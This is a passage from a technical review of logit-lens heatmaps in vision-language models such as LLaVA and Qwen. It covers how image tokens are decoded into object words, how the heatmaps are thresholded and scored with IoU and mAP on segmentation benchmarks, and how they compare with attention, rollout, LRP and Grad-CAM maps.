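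But the two scores differ in more than the use of ranks. The probability score is the highest value of any token in any layer. The rank score takes the median over the region's tokens in each layer and feeds these medians to a small trained classifier. Using the median doesn't explain the gap, because a version that used the best token instead still scored at least 0.86 on both models on the development data. The remaining explanations are the switch to ranks and the trained weighting of layers, which the experiment doesn't separate.

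The test is also a more difficult use of the probability score than a heatmap, because it applies one threshold to all photographs and words, and the highest probability depends strongly on the word. In one of Jiang and colleagues' LLaVA examples, which shows men in uniform around a table with a sheet cake, the highest probability is 99.99% for "cake", 88% for "table" and 57% for "chair". A heatmap compares only the patches of one picture, for one word.

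### At what depth object words appear

Object words usually become readable late in the language model in both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL-2B. When Neo and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen2-VL-2B with 253 photographs, the best layer was on average 25.1 out of 29. A few image tokens in Qwen already decoded to the object's name in the early layers, which did not happen in LLaVA.

These averages hide large differences between objects. In the LLaVA-1.6 examples from *Encoded but Unused*, the plate becomes readable only in the middle layers, but "hat" and "bowl" are already top words over a hat and a bowl in the earliest layers, with "red" and "glass" appearing later. The same paper trained a separate classifier on the rank scores of each layer. In Qwen2.5-VL, evidence for objects and colours rose sharply near the final layer, while evidence for materials such as wood or metal was strong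 from the early layers on. In LLaVA-1.6, evidence for objects grew more gradually. The paper concludes that there is no universal layer at which visual information becomes accessible.

### One layer or the maximum over layers

Anyone using a single layer therefore has to find a good one for each model. Li and colleagues took 500 photographs from GQA, a collection with labelled objects, and counted, for each layer, the image tokens whose top word named a labelled object. They chose layer 25 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and the final layer for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

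*Angular Supervision* always uses the final layer, on the grounds that only its output is directly aligned with the unembedding matrix. This is a good argument for text positions but a weaker one for image tokens, because training compares the final layer's output with the correct next word only at text positions. Li and colleagues' results for LLaVA also count against always using the final layer.

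Jiang and colleagues avoid choosing a layer by taking the maximum over all layers. If "cat" peaks at layer 20 over the cat's ear and at layer 27 over its tail, each patch gets its own peak value. The maximum also helps when function words outrank the object's word in some layers. If tokens A and C in the table were the same image token at layers 22 and 27, the heatmap would keep the 0.84.

The disadvantage is that one misleading layer is enough to make a patch light up. With 32 layers, a patch of lawn has 32 chances to match "cat" by accident. Early layers are a particular risk because their vectors differ most from those the unembedding matrix was trained on. *PatchLens* points out that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks highly at layer 10. The maximum still counts that word, so a bright patch shows that the word was readable at some layer, but not necessarily at the last one.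 Neighbouring patches may also get their values from different layers, in which case the heatmap does not show the model's state at any single layer.

### Following an image through the encoder's layers

Li and colleagues used the logit lens to study what each layer of the image encoder adds. They removed all encoder layers after a chosen one, sent the resulting patch vectors through the connector and the language model as usual, and decoded the image tokens at layer 25 of the language model. Repeating this for every encoder layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B gives a series of maps for the same photograph.

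The basic result, called a token map, is a grid in which each cell contains the top word of one image token. It doesn't require choosing a word in advance, but it discards all the lower-ranked words at each patch. If "bear" comes a close second to "in" at a patch, the token map shows only "in", whereas a heatmap for "bear" would still give that patch some value.

Li and colleagues turn words into regions by writing a list of keywords for each main object. The list for the bear is "bear", "head", "eye", "nose" and "paw". A patch whose top word is on the list gets the bear's colour. The algorithm labels any other patch using the most frequent word among the eight patches around it, ignoring punctuation and other meaningless tokens. If several words are tied, it uses the one closest to the patch. If the chosen word is on none of the lists, the patch gets the label "others", and if all the neighbours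 are meaningless, it becomes background.

Suppose a patch decodes to "in", and of its eight neighbours, four decode to "bear", two to "rock" and two to a comma. The vote among the neighbours labels the patch "bear". The resulting segmentation map has fewer holes than the token map, but some of its smoothness comes from the voting rather than the model.

With only the first few encoder layers, most patches decoded to punctuation or blanks. Across 50 photographs from GQA, attribute words such as "fur" and "yellow" became more common from about layer 5, peaked around layer 15, and then dropped quickly as object names such as "bear" and "rock" replaced them. The coloured regions came closer to the shapes of the objects over the same layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the encoder works in two stages, first recognizing local features and then assigning them to objects.

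They checked this with POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a picture contains a given object. They ignored the model's written answer and counted a "yes" if the object's name or a listed synonym appeared anywhere in the token map. Accuracy stayed around 50%, the same as guessing, until about encoder layer 11 and then rose steadily. With the full encoder, the token map did almost as well as LLaVA's own answers.

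The two-stage account is plausible, but the experiment can't fully establish it. LLaVA's developers trained the connector on the output of a nearly complete encoder, so a patch vector from layer 8 differs from the connector's training inputs. If the vector doesn't decode to "bear", the information may be missing, or the connector may fail to translate it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training a new connector for each layer would be more rigorous, but argue that the existing one should still work because the encoder's final vector is a sum that includes the output of every earlier layer. The language model also processes the tokens for 25 layers before anyone decodes them, so part of the change from "fur" to "bear" may happen there.

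### Choosing the word

Jiang and colleagues segment an image by having LLaVA name the object and then making a heatmap for that name. This makes the procedure automatic, and LLaVA's word may fit its image tokens better than a dataset's label would. But if LLaVA labels a fox as a dog, the heatmap shows where the image matches "dog". A user who supplies the word avoids this problem and can also make heatmaps for objects that LLaVA would not name.

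Small differences in the query word can matter. In Li and colleagues' token map of the bear on a log, more than fifty patches have "logs" as their top word and only two have "log", so "logs" would be the better query here. The map shows only the top word for each patch, so "log" may still have had a fair share of the probability at the same patches.

Patches can also decode to the names of an object's parts instead of the whole object. Another of Li and colleagues' examples shows a child on skis. The patches over the child decode to "hat", "eyes", "leg", "boot" and pieces of words such as "glo" and "jack", presumably from "glove" and "jacket". "Child" is the top word at only three patches, all next to patches that decode to "snow". A heatmap for "child" might therefore outline the figure less well than one that combines words for clothes and body parts.

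Patches may also decode to words in another language. In Neo and colleagues' picture of a switch, some patches decode to the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean. Li and colleagues' token maps for Qwen2.5-VL mix English and Chinese, which they attribute to the large share of Chinese text in the model's training data. The vocabulary can also contain several versions of a word in the same language. *Encoded but Unused* looks up four versions for each concept, with and without a capital letter and with and without a leading space, and uses the best rank among them.

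If the heatmap uses probabilities, one can add the values for such alternatives. The softmax divides a total of 1 among the vocabulary tokens, so if a patch's probabilities are 0.30 for "cat", 0.25 for "kitten" and 0.05 for "Cat", the probability that the next token is one of the three is 0.60. This sum stays the same when probability moves between the three words, but it still falls when probability moves to "the" or "in".

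### Words of several tokens

If the vocabulary splits a name into pieces, one has to combine their probabilities. Suppose it splits "toothbrush" into "tooth" and "brush". The table shows three ways to combine the two probabilities, using invented values for two patches.

| Patch | "tooth" | "brush" | Maximum | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a toothbrush | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
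| On a hairbrush | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Jiang and colleagues take the maximum when they judge whether an object is present and the mean when they segment. *CircuitProbe* (2025), which studies how language models process video, takes the sum. For a given word, the sum is the mean multiplied by the number of tokens, so the two heatmaps differ only in scale. The maximum produces a different heatmap, which separates the two brushes less well in this example.

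All three give the hairbrush a high value because "brush" is part of both names. Jiang and colleagues mention this as a limitation, because tokens that occur in many different words add noise.

The probability that the model would write "toothbrush" is the probability of "tooth" multiplied by the probability of "brush" after "tooth". None of the combinations equals this. The vector at an image token yields a prediction for only one next token, so the second factor isn't available. One could use only the first token, but it is often ambiguous. In the picture of the skiing child, several patches decode to "je", which could start "jeans" or "jersey".

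*Angular Supervision* combines a word's tokens before decoding. It averages their rows in the unembedding matrix, which is equivalent to averaging their logits, and uses the result as the direction of the whole word. A patch then scores high only if the tokens match well on average, so a very low logit for "tooth" lowers a hairbrush's score for "toothbrush" more than it would if one averaged probabilities.

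To handle a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt", the same paper averages the directions of "lady", "blue" and "shirt". This makes longer descriptions possible, but the average ignores word order, so "the blue lady with the shirt" would produce exactly the same heatmap.

### Why the question does not change the heatmap

The heatmap is the same for every question because of the language model's causal mask. The mask adds minus infinity to the attention score between a position and any later one, and the softmax turns that into a weight of zero, so the image tokens can't attend to a question that follows them. *Encoded but Unused* explains that its rank scores don't depend on the question for the same reason, and notes that most current VLMs put the image first.

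*Angular Supervision*, by contrast, describes the image tokens as mixed with the text tokens inside the language model. With a causal mask, only text that comes before the image can affect the image tokens. Prompts often include such text. In the format that *Encoded but Unused* used for Qwen2.5-VL, the image follows a standard sentence telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. The image tokens can attend to that sentence, but it is the same for every question. If a user typed the question before attaching the image, the heatmap could change with the question.

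Because the heatmaps don't depend on the question, one run is enough for every later question. But this also means a heatmap can't single out the object a question is about. In a picture with two cats, the heatmap for "cat" covers both, even if the question is about the one on the left. When LLaVA supplies the word, the question can affect which word it writes, and so which heatmap one looks at, but it doesn't change the heatmap for each word.

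The mask also applies among the image tokens, which enter the language model row by row from the top left. Within the language model, the first image token can't draw on any other part of the picture, while the last can draw on all 575 others. The image encoder has already mixed information in all directions, so the top rows have some context, but the context added by the language model is available mainly to patches further down.

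Some of the words at a patch do seem to come from other positions. Neo and colleagues tested this on their picture of apples, where number words appear over the background. They replaced the background tokens with an average token before the language model processed them, which removed the patches' own contribution. The number words still appeared at the same positions, so they must have come from elsewhere in the input or from the language model's own processing. A heatmap for one of these number words would highlight patches that contain nothing to count.

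## Turning a heatmap into a mask and scoring it against ground truth

To score a heatmap, researchers usually enlarge it to the size of the image, apply a threshold, and compare the result with a ground-truth mask, in which people have labelled every pixel as part of the object or not. How they do each step can change the score, even for the same heatmap.

### From patch values to a mask

Many tests follow the steps of Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), who compared ways of explaining image classifiers in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. They enlarged the patch grid with bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest patch values and so produces smooth transitions instead of square blocks. They then used each heatmap's mean as its threshold, counting pixels with values above it as part of the object.

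Thresholding at the mean requires no labelled masks and adapts to heatmaps with very different ranges. But the resulting mask depends on the size of the values as well as their order. Suppose a cat fills 100 of 576 patches, and the heatmap is 0.90 at the 20 patches on the face, 0.04 at the 80 patches on the body, and 0.01 at the 476 background patches. The mean is 0.045, so the mask contains only the face, although every cat patch scores higher than every background patch. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.04 would select the whole cat. Averaging the logarithms of the values would also work, because their mean corresponds to a probability of 0.014.

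Thresholding at the mean also produces a mask for every word. Unless a heatmap is completely flat, some of its pixels are above average, so "cat" gets a mask even in a photograph without a cat. A fixed threshold, such as a probability of 0.01, can leave the mask empty, but someone has to choose it for each model and method.

### Pixel accuracy and IoU

Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels that the mask labels correctly, whether as object or as background. IoU, the overlap of the two masks divided by their union, is stricter:

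$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of object pixels inside the mask, $FP$ the number of background pixels inside it, and $FN$ the number of object pixels outside it. The IoU of the background uses the same formula, with the area outside the mask as the prediction. The mIoU is a mean of several IoU values, and papers differ in which values they average.

Suppose again that an object fills 100 of 576 patches, and a mask marks 120 patches, 80 of them on the object. The mask wrongly marks 40 patches, misses 20, and correctly leaves out 436. Its accuracy is (80 + 436) / 576, or 0.90. The object's IoU is 80 / 140, or 0.57, and the background's is 436 / 496, or 0.88. The table compares this mask with two that require no heatmap.

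| Mask | Accuracy | Object IoU | Background IoU | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 patches, 80 of them right | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Empty | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Every patch marked | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The empty mask still gets an accuracy of 0.83 and a mean IoU (mIoU) of 0.41, because most of the picture is background. An mIoU of 0.45 would therefore be poor if the mean includes the background, but much better if it doesn't. The mIoU function in TorchMetrics, a library for computing such scores, includes the background unless the user switches it off, according to Lightning AI's *Mean Intersection over Union (mIoU)*.

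### Average precision

Average precision (AP) avoids choosing a threshold by covering all of them. Precision is the share of marked pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the mask marks. In the example above, they are 0.67 and 0.80. Lowering the threshold marks more pixels, so recall rises or stays the same, while precision usually falls. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, define the average precision of a set of heatmaps as

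$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_l \mathrm{Prec}(\tau_l)\,\big(\mathrm{Rec}(\tau_l) - \mathrm{Rec}(\tau_{l-1})\big)$$

where the thresholds $\tau_l$ run from high to low. Each precision value counts in proportion to the recall gained at that step.

If five patches, ranked from highest to lowest heatmap value, show cat, cat, sofa, cat and sofa, recall rises by a third each time the mask gains a cat patch. Precision at those three points is 1, 1 and 3/4, so the AP, the average of these, is 0.92. A heatmap with random values has an average AP roughly equal to the object's share of the picture. The heatmap with the bright face has an AP of 1 because it ranks all the cat patches first, but thresholding it at the mean gives an object IoU of only 0.20.

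The mean average precision (mAP) in these tests usually averages AP over images or image-word pairs. When AP is computed separately for each heatmap, differences in scale between heatmaps don't affect the score. Choe and colleagues instead rescale each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, then pool the pixels of all test images. Heatmaps score higher under their version when the same threshold works on every image, which is closer to the needs of a user who has to set one threshold in advance.

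### The test sets

ImageNet-Segmentation has 4,276 photographs from 445 categories, and most of the photographs show one main object. Both Gandelsman and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues tested their heatmaps on it. The masks distinguish only object from background. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, a replication that builds on Chefer and colleagues' code, specify that the mIoU is the mean over those two classes. An empty mask would therefore score well above zero.

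The test also assumes that the object's name is known. Gandelsman and colleagues take it from the dataset, while Jiang and colleagues have LLaVA supply it. *ConceptAttention* shortens the dataset's names to single tokens, for example from "Maltese dog" to "dog". When a picture has only one main object, a heatmap can score well by finding whatever stands out, without distinguishing a dog from a cat. In the *ConceptAttention* results, DINO's attention map gets a higher mIoU than CLIP's patch heatmap, even though DINO is an encoder that takes no text.

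COCO's photographs usually show several kinds of object, often small and partly hidden, so a heatmap has to highlight the right one. Some researchers score it by giving every part of the picture one label from a fixed list. *CAPTOR* (2026), which learns to label patches by counting which caption words appear together with them, does this with COCO's object classes and no background class. Its mIoU averages over 78 classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one, whereas accuracy depends mostly on the common ones. One change to the method raised the share of correctly labelled microwave cells from 0.25 to 0.34 but lowered the mIoU from 0.550 to 0.548. *CAPTOR* also reports that its comparison with a competing method, Talk2DINO, comes out differently on accuracy and mIoU.

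Other tests on COCO and PASCAL VOC do count the background as a class. *Synthetic Captions for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Segmentation* (2025) explains that a pixel becomes background when the model's confidence in every listed class falls below a threshold specific to the model and dataset. The paper points out that this rule can treat a patch of lawn as background only because "grass" isn't on the list, when the model might have labelled it confidently with that word. It therefore recommends datasets such as Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which every pixel has a label.

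RefCOCO uses photographs from COCO, but the target is one particular object, described by a phrase such as "the cat on the left". The score is the IoU for that object alone, without the background. If a picture shows two cats of the same size, a heatmap for "cat" that outlines both perfectly gets an IoU of only 0.5, because half of the marked area belongs to the wrong cat.

Papers on RefCOCO report two averages, and *Blind to Position, Biased in Language* (2025) gives both. The mIoU is the mean IoU over phrases. The overall IoU (oIoU) divides the sum of all intersections by the sum of all unions, so large objects dominate it. Suppose a mask for a bus shares 18,000 pixels with the ground truth out of a union of 20,000, and a mask for a cup shares 20 out of 200. The mIoU is 0.50 and the oIoU is 0.89.

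Many RefCOCO methods choose among masks proposed by a segmentation model such as SAM instead of thresholding a heatmap. Their scores therefore depend on the segmentation model as well as on the heatmap. *Blind to Position, Biased in Language* puts the upper limit of this approach at an mIoU of 74.39% with SAM's proposals.

### Why scores do not transfer

The *ConceptAttention* results show how much the test matters. They include CLIP's patch heatmap on three sets of images:

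| Test set | Rule for making the mask | Accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Segmentation | Threshold at the mean | 75.21% | 54.50% |
| PASCAL VOC, 930 images with one class each | Threshold at the mean | 75.00% | 56.24% |
| PASCAL VOC, 1,449 images, some with several classes | Highest-scoring word at each patch | 73.84% | 38.10% |

The mIoU drops by 18 points between the two PASCAL VOC tests, although the accuracy hardly changes. One reason is that the method can confuse one class with another in the second test, whereas in the first it only had to separate a known object from the background. But the images, the rule for making the mask and the classes in the average also changed, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

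Equally good heatmaps could therefore score 54% on ImageNet-Segmentation and 25% on COCO. Determining which of two methods is better requires running both on the same images, with the same words, resolution and way of choosing the threshold.

### A COCO protocol in detail

In their COCO test, Feucht and colleagues used 128 photographs to choose the threshold and 512 others to measure the score. For each photograph, they made one heatmap for every category present whose name is a single vocabulary token. If a picture showed three people, the ground truth for "person" covered all three. The 512 photographs gave 1,216 image-category pairs. The score is an average over these pairs, so small objects such as cups count as much as large ones such as buses.

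For each method and model, 60 thresholds were tried, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The best ones were very low. For the plain logit lens, the best threshold was 0.0044 on Qwen3-VL-2B and 0.0003 on Qwen3-VL-8B, a difference of about 15 times, so neither model's threshold would have been right for the other. A threshold of 0.5 would probably have left most masks empty.

They also reduced the ground truth to the token grid instead of enlarging the heatmap to the size of the image, and counted a token as part of an object if more than 10% of its pixels were. By this rule, 15.7% of the tokens were positive. An empty mask would be 84.3% accurate, so Feucht and colleagues left accuracy out.

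Their mIoU must leave out the background too, because an empty mask would score about 0.42 if the background were included, and the highest mIoU they report is 0.249. Without the background, an empty mask scores 0, and the easiest baseline is to mark every token. That baseline's IoU is the object's share of the picture, which would be about 0.157 on average.

### How the choice of threshold can flatter a method

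Choe and colleagues documented this problem in weakly supervised object localization, where researchers train a classifier on images with class labels only, make a heatmap for the class, and draw a box around the area above a threshold. The standard baseline, class activation mapping (CAM) from 2016, tends to highlight the most distinctive part of an object. Later researchers tried to spread the heatmap over the whole object and reported large gains. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, the share of images with both the right class and a good box rose from 49.4% to 62.3%.

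Much of this progress disappeared when Choe and colleagues tested CAM and five later methods under a common protocol, using three network architectures and three datasets. They gave each method the same number of labelled images for tuning and scored it without relying on a fixed threshold. CAM averaged 63.8%, and the best later method scored 0.2 points higher.

In one of their examples, CAM's heatmap has a sharp peak on a duck's face, while the heatmaps from two later methods extend over the body. At a fixed threshold, the wider heatmaps give a larger box. But when each method uses its own best threshold, the boxes are about equally good. The later methods had mainly changed the distribution of values, which has the same effect as taking the logarithm in the cat example. Thresholds weren't the only cause, since the earlier papers also differed in their training settings and in how much labelled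 data they used for tuning.

For boxes, Choe and colleagues' remedy was to report accuracy at the best threshold. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, object that finding this threshold requires the test set's labels, which a real user wouldn't have. When they instead chose the threshold using separate validation images with human-drawn boxes, CAM's accuracy on CUB fell only from 70.40% to 69.50%. With validation boxes from an automatic method called Selective Search, it fell from 69.89% to 27.97%. Those boxes matched the real ones poorly, with an average IoU of 0.40.

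This supports Feucht and colleagues' use of separate images with accurate masks. A threshold is a single number, so 128 photographs should be enough to set it. Jiang and colleagues say in their main text only that they apply a threshold, so their mAP is easier to compare with other results than their mIoU is.

Using the ground truth to select other settings can inflate a method's score in the same way. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) marks the top 60% of each attention map and, for every class in every image, keeps the attention head whose mask has the highest IoU with the ground truth. This shows that some head outlines the object, but not that a user could identify that head without the ground truth. With enough heads, some masks would fit fairly well by chance even if the maps were random. Picking the best layer for a logit lens heatmap separately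 for each test image would create the same problem.

### What the coarse grid costs

A mask made of whole 14-pixel patches can't follow an object's outline exactly, which lowers IoU most for small objects. The table shows the highest IoU such a mask can reach for a square object whose edges run through the middle of patches.

| Width of the object | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|
| 14 pixels | 0.25 |
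| 28 pixels | 0.50 |
| 56 pixels | 0.68 |
| 140 pixels | 0.84 |

The smallest object has the area of one patch but covers a quarter of each of four patches. Marking all four gives an area four times too large, and marking only one is even worse because it misses three quarters of the object. LLaVA shrinks large photographs, so an object 27 pixels wide in a 640-pixel-wide picture becomes 14 pixels wide. Interpolation can place the edge of the mask inside a patch, but it bases the edge's position on neighbouring patch values rather than the object's outline.

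Scoring on the token grid, as Feucht and colleagues do, removes this penalty. Under their 10% rule, all four patches around the small object would count as object, and a mask that marks exactly those four would get an IoU of 1 instead of 0.25. The rule is fair to a method that has only one value per token. But the score is a weaker measure of how closely the mask would fit the object in the photograph, and it isn't comparable to a score computed on pixels. Very small objects can also drop out of the ground truth, because a patch counts as object only if the object fills more than 10% of it.

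### Controls

An empty mask and a mask that covers everything are the easiest controls to compute because they require only the ground truth. Their scores provide baselines for judging a given accuracy or mIoU on a particular test set, and show whether the mIoU includes the background.

A blob in the middle of the image is a stronger baseline, because photographers tend to put the main object there. Choe and colleagues used a round blob that fades toward the edges and is the same for every image. On ImageNet, its best box was good enough for 52.5% of the images, compared with 63.5% for CAM. On the bird photographs, the blob reached 59.7%, and two thirds of the models they trained on those photographs with randomly chosen settings did worse. A decoded heatmap that doesn't clearly beat the blob may reflect little more than where photographers tend to place objects.

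The next control is to score the heatmap of a wrong word against the same mask. For a cat on a sofa, the wrong word could be "sofa", or something unrelated such as "bus". If the heatmap for "bus" outlines the cat almost as well as the one for "cat" does, the method separates foreground from background but its output depends little on the word. Some older methods, such as raw attention and rollout (which combines the attention maps of all layers), fail this test because they give the same map for every class, as Chefer and colleagues note. In their pictures with two different objects, most of the methods they compared produced nearly the same heatmap for both.

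Feucht and colleagues build their modified logit lens from the weights of selected attention heads. To test whether the selection matters, they also built one from an equal number of random heads. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the random heads reached an mIoU of 0.167, slightly above the 0.161 of the plain logit lens, and both were close to the 0.157 for marking every token. The two differed more in mAP, at 0.302 for the random heads and 0.374 for the plain logit lens. The plain logit lens therefore ranked the tokens better than its mIoU alone would suggest, and using a single threshold for all words probably discarded much of the information in that ranking.

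The last control is a word for an object that isn't in the picture. Most of the tests described here omit this control. Feucht and colleagues' localization test covers only categories that are present, and Choe and colleagues score only the correct class, to separate localization from classification. A method could therefore score well on these tests even if it produced a convincing mask for "cat" in every photograph without a cat.

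Jiang and colleagues and Feucht and colleagues both tested absent objects separately, and found that a word's highest probability in an image was generally higher when the image contained the object. This is encouraging, but they didn't test the masks that the segmentation thresholds produce. Those thresholds are so low that the probability of an absent object's word could easily exceed them at a few patches.

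False alarms can also outnumber correct masks because most objects are absent from most pictures. Feucht and colleagues' 512 photographs and 56 single-token categories make 28,672 pairs, and the object is in the image in 1,216 of them. If just 5% of the other 27,456 pairs produced a mask, there would be about 1,370 false masks, more than the 1,216 pairs with an object to find. One can measure false alarms by applying the threshold from the localization test to absent words and reporting how often the mask isn't empty and how much of the picture it covers. This test would be pointless with a threshold at each heatmap's mean, since practically every absent word would get a mask.

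## Comparing decoded heatmaps with attention maps and Grad-CAM

Before researchers decoded patches into words, they usually made heatmaps for transformers from attention weights or gradients. Many of these older maps also highlight objects, so a decoded heatmap has to highlight them better or provide information the older maps lack.

### How the other heatmaps work

Raw attention is the simplest method. For CLIP, the map usually shows how strongly the class token attends to each patch in the last layer, averaged over heads. It shows which patches the class token takes information from, but not what that information is about. The calculation uses no text, so the map is the same for "cat", "sofa" and "bus". In a VLM, researchers instead take the weights from a text position, such as the last token of the question. That position can draw on the text before it, so the map changes with the question.

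A large weight on a patch in the last layer doesn't necessarily point to the right place in the picture, because the patch's vector already contains information from other patches. Attention rollout follows the attention back through all the layers. It averages each layer's attention matrix over heads to get $A^l$, adds the identity matrix $I$ for the vector that the layer carries forward, halves the sum so that each row still adds up to 1, and multiplies the results:

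$$R = \hat{A}^{L}\,\hat{A}^{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}^{1}, \qquad \hat{A}^{l} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^l + I\right)$$

Suppose an encoder has two layers. In the second, the class token attends only to patch 1. In the first, both the class token and patch 1 attend only to patch 2. Raw attention highlights patch 1, but rollout gives patch 1 a value of 0.25 and patch 2 a value of 0.5. In CLIP, rollout doesn't depend on the word either. It shows where information could have come from, even if that information has no effect on the output.

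Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score of a chosen class among the parts of the image by passing it backwards through the network. At each step, each input receives a share in proportion to what it contributed. If a neuron with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, the first gets 6 and the second 2. A variant called partial LRP stops at the last attention layer. Chefer and colleagues found that the maps from both methods hardly changed from one class to another, although in principle they depend on the class.

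Grad-CAM measures how sensitive the score is to a layer's activations. Its inventors designed it for convolutional networks, and the usual version for transformers works on the last attention layer. If $s$ is the score and $\alpha_i^h$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to patch $i$, each head gets one importance value, its average gradient over the $N$ patches, and the map is the weighted sum of the heads' attention maps with negative values set to zero:

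$$g^h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha_i^h}, \qquad G_i = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_h g^h \alpha_i^h\Big)$$

In CLIP, $s$ is the similarity between the image and a text, so the map depends on the word.

The gradient-weighted method of Chefer and colleagues combines the ideas behind rollout, LRP and Grad-CAM. In every layer, it multiplies the LRP relevance $R^l$ of each attention weight by that weight's gradient, sets negative products to zero, and averages over heads. It then multiplies the layers together as rollout does:

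$$C = \bar{A}^{L}\cdots\bar{A}^{1}, \qquad \bar{A}^{l} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A^l \odot R^l)^+\big]$$

This map also depends on the word and shows which patches could have raised the score through attention. The same researchers later published a simpler version that uses the attention weights in place of $R^l$.

### How the patch decomposition differs from Grad-CAM

For CLIP's last layer, the decomposition and Grad-CAM turn out to be closely related. The layer's direct contribution to the score is a sum over heads and patches:

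$$\sum_{h}\sum_{i} \alpha_i^h\, v_i^h, \qquad v_i^h = \langle P\,W_{VO}^h z_i,\; M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle$$

The value $v_i^h$ measures how well the information at patch $i$ matches the text, and it is also the derivative of the sum with respect to $\alpha_i^h$. If we ignore the last MLP and the normalization steps, multiplying each attention weight by its own gradient therefore gives exactly the patch's contribution. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all patches first, which removes the information about which patches match the text.

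Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 each to a patch of cat and a patch of grass, and $v$ for "cat" is 0.8 at the cat patch and −0.2 at the grass patch. The decomposition gives the cat patch 0.40 and the grass patch −0.10. Grad-CAM gives the head an importance of 0.3, so both patches get 0.15. Grad-CAM can still locate the cat if some heads attend mainly to it, but it can't separate two patches to which every head attends equally.

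### Scores for image encoders

Gandelsman and colleagues ran all of these methods on CLIP with the ImageNet-Segmentation photographs:

| Heatmap from CLIP | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch decomposition | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| Raw attention | 65.67 | 43.83 | 76.05 |
| Partial LRP | 61.49 | 40.71 | 72.29 |
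| Rollout | 60.63 | 40.64 | 74.47 |
| LRP | 52.81 | 33.57 | 54.37 |

The decomposition scores highest on all three metrics. It leads Chefer and colleagues' method by 7.0 points on mIoU but by 3.3 on mAP. Since mAP doesn't depend on a threshold, part of the mIoU gap may come from how the heatmap's values are distributed rather than how well they rank the pixels.

Raw attention can't distinguish a cat from a bus, but it comes within 5.6 points of the decomposition's mAP because most of the photographs show one main object.

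Grad-CAM does slightly better than raw attention on mIoU but 5.8 points worse on mAP. This may be partly because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which leaves many patches tied.

The comparison may favour the decomposition because Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted the average heatmap over all ImageNet classes from their own heatmaps. The same subtraction would reduce raw attention and rollout maps to zero, since they are identical for every class, but it might have improved the gradient-based maps. The table doesn't include gradient-based maps with this subtraction, so it doesn't separate the benefit of the decomposition from that of the subtraction.

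Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with encoders other than CLIP, after translating their contributions into CLIP's space:

| Encoder | Heatmap | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | Patch decomposition | 77.19 | 52.91 | 83.05 |
| DeiT | Chefer and colleagues | 73.07 | 47.85 | 78.70 |
| DeiT | Grad-CAM | 65.33 | 46.25 | 71.29 |
| DINO | Patch decomposition | 75.77 | 48.63 | 81.11 |
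| DINO | Chefer and colleagues | 73.09 | 45.41 | 80.80 |
| DINO | Grad-CAM | 70.45 | 43.09 | 74.81 |

The methods rank in the same order on mIoU and mAP as they did for CLIP, but the decomposition's lead in mAP shrinks to 0.3 points for DINO. On pixel accuracy, Chefer and colleagues' method is ahead of Grad-CAM for both of these encoders, whereas it was slightly behind for CLIP.

Chefer and colleagues' code doesn't support Swin or MaxViT. The decomposition's mIoU was 43.38% for Swin and 42.37% for MaxViT, compared with 23.60% and 17.05% for Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM values are probably wrong or follow a different definition of mIoU. If mIoU is the average of the IoUs for object and background, it must be at least half the pixel accuracy, because neither union can be larger than the whole image. Grad-CAM's pixel accuracy was 59.73% and 47.32%, so its mIoU should have been at least 29.9% and 23.7%.

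### Scores inside LLaVA

Jiang and colleagues used the same test to compare the logit lens in LLaVA-1.5 with maps from LLaVA's own CLIP encoder. The encoder takes larger images than the usual CLIP models, which probably explains why its scores differ slightly from those above.

| Heatmap | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, logit lens | 76.16 | 54.26 | 79.90 |
| CLIP, patch decomposition | 75.57 | 53.60 | 80.22 |
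| CLIP, raw attention | 69.81 | 45.19 | 77.30 |
| LLaVA, raw attention | 67.28 | 39.27 | 73.96 |

Jiang and colleagues report an 8.03% improvement in mAP over LLaVA's raw attention. This is a relative gain, from 73.96 to 79.90, or 5.9 points in absolute terms.

The logit lens and the CLIP decomposition score almost the same. The logit lens is 0.6 points better on accuracy and 0.7 better on mIoU, but 0.3 worse on mAP. On this test, passing the image through a language model with billions of parameters barely helped locate the object. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the concept comes from the vision side.

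Jiang and colleagues didn't run either gradient-based method, Grad-CAM or Chefer and colleagues', on LLaVA. The table's only baseline from inside the language model is raw attention, which scored lower than the encoder's raw attention on every metric.

### Why averaged attention is a weak baseline

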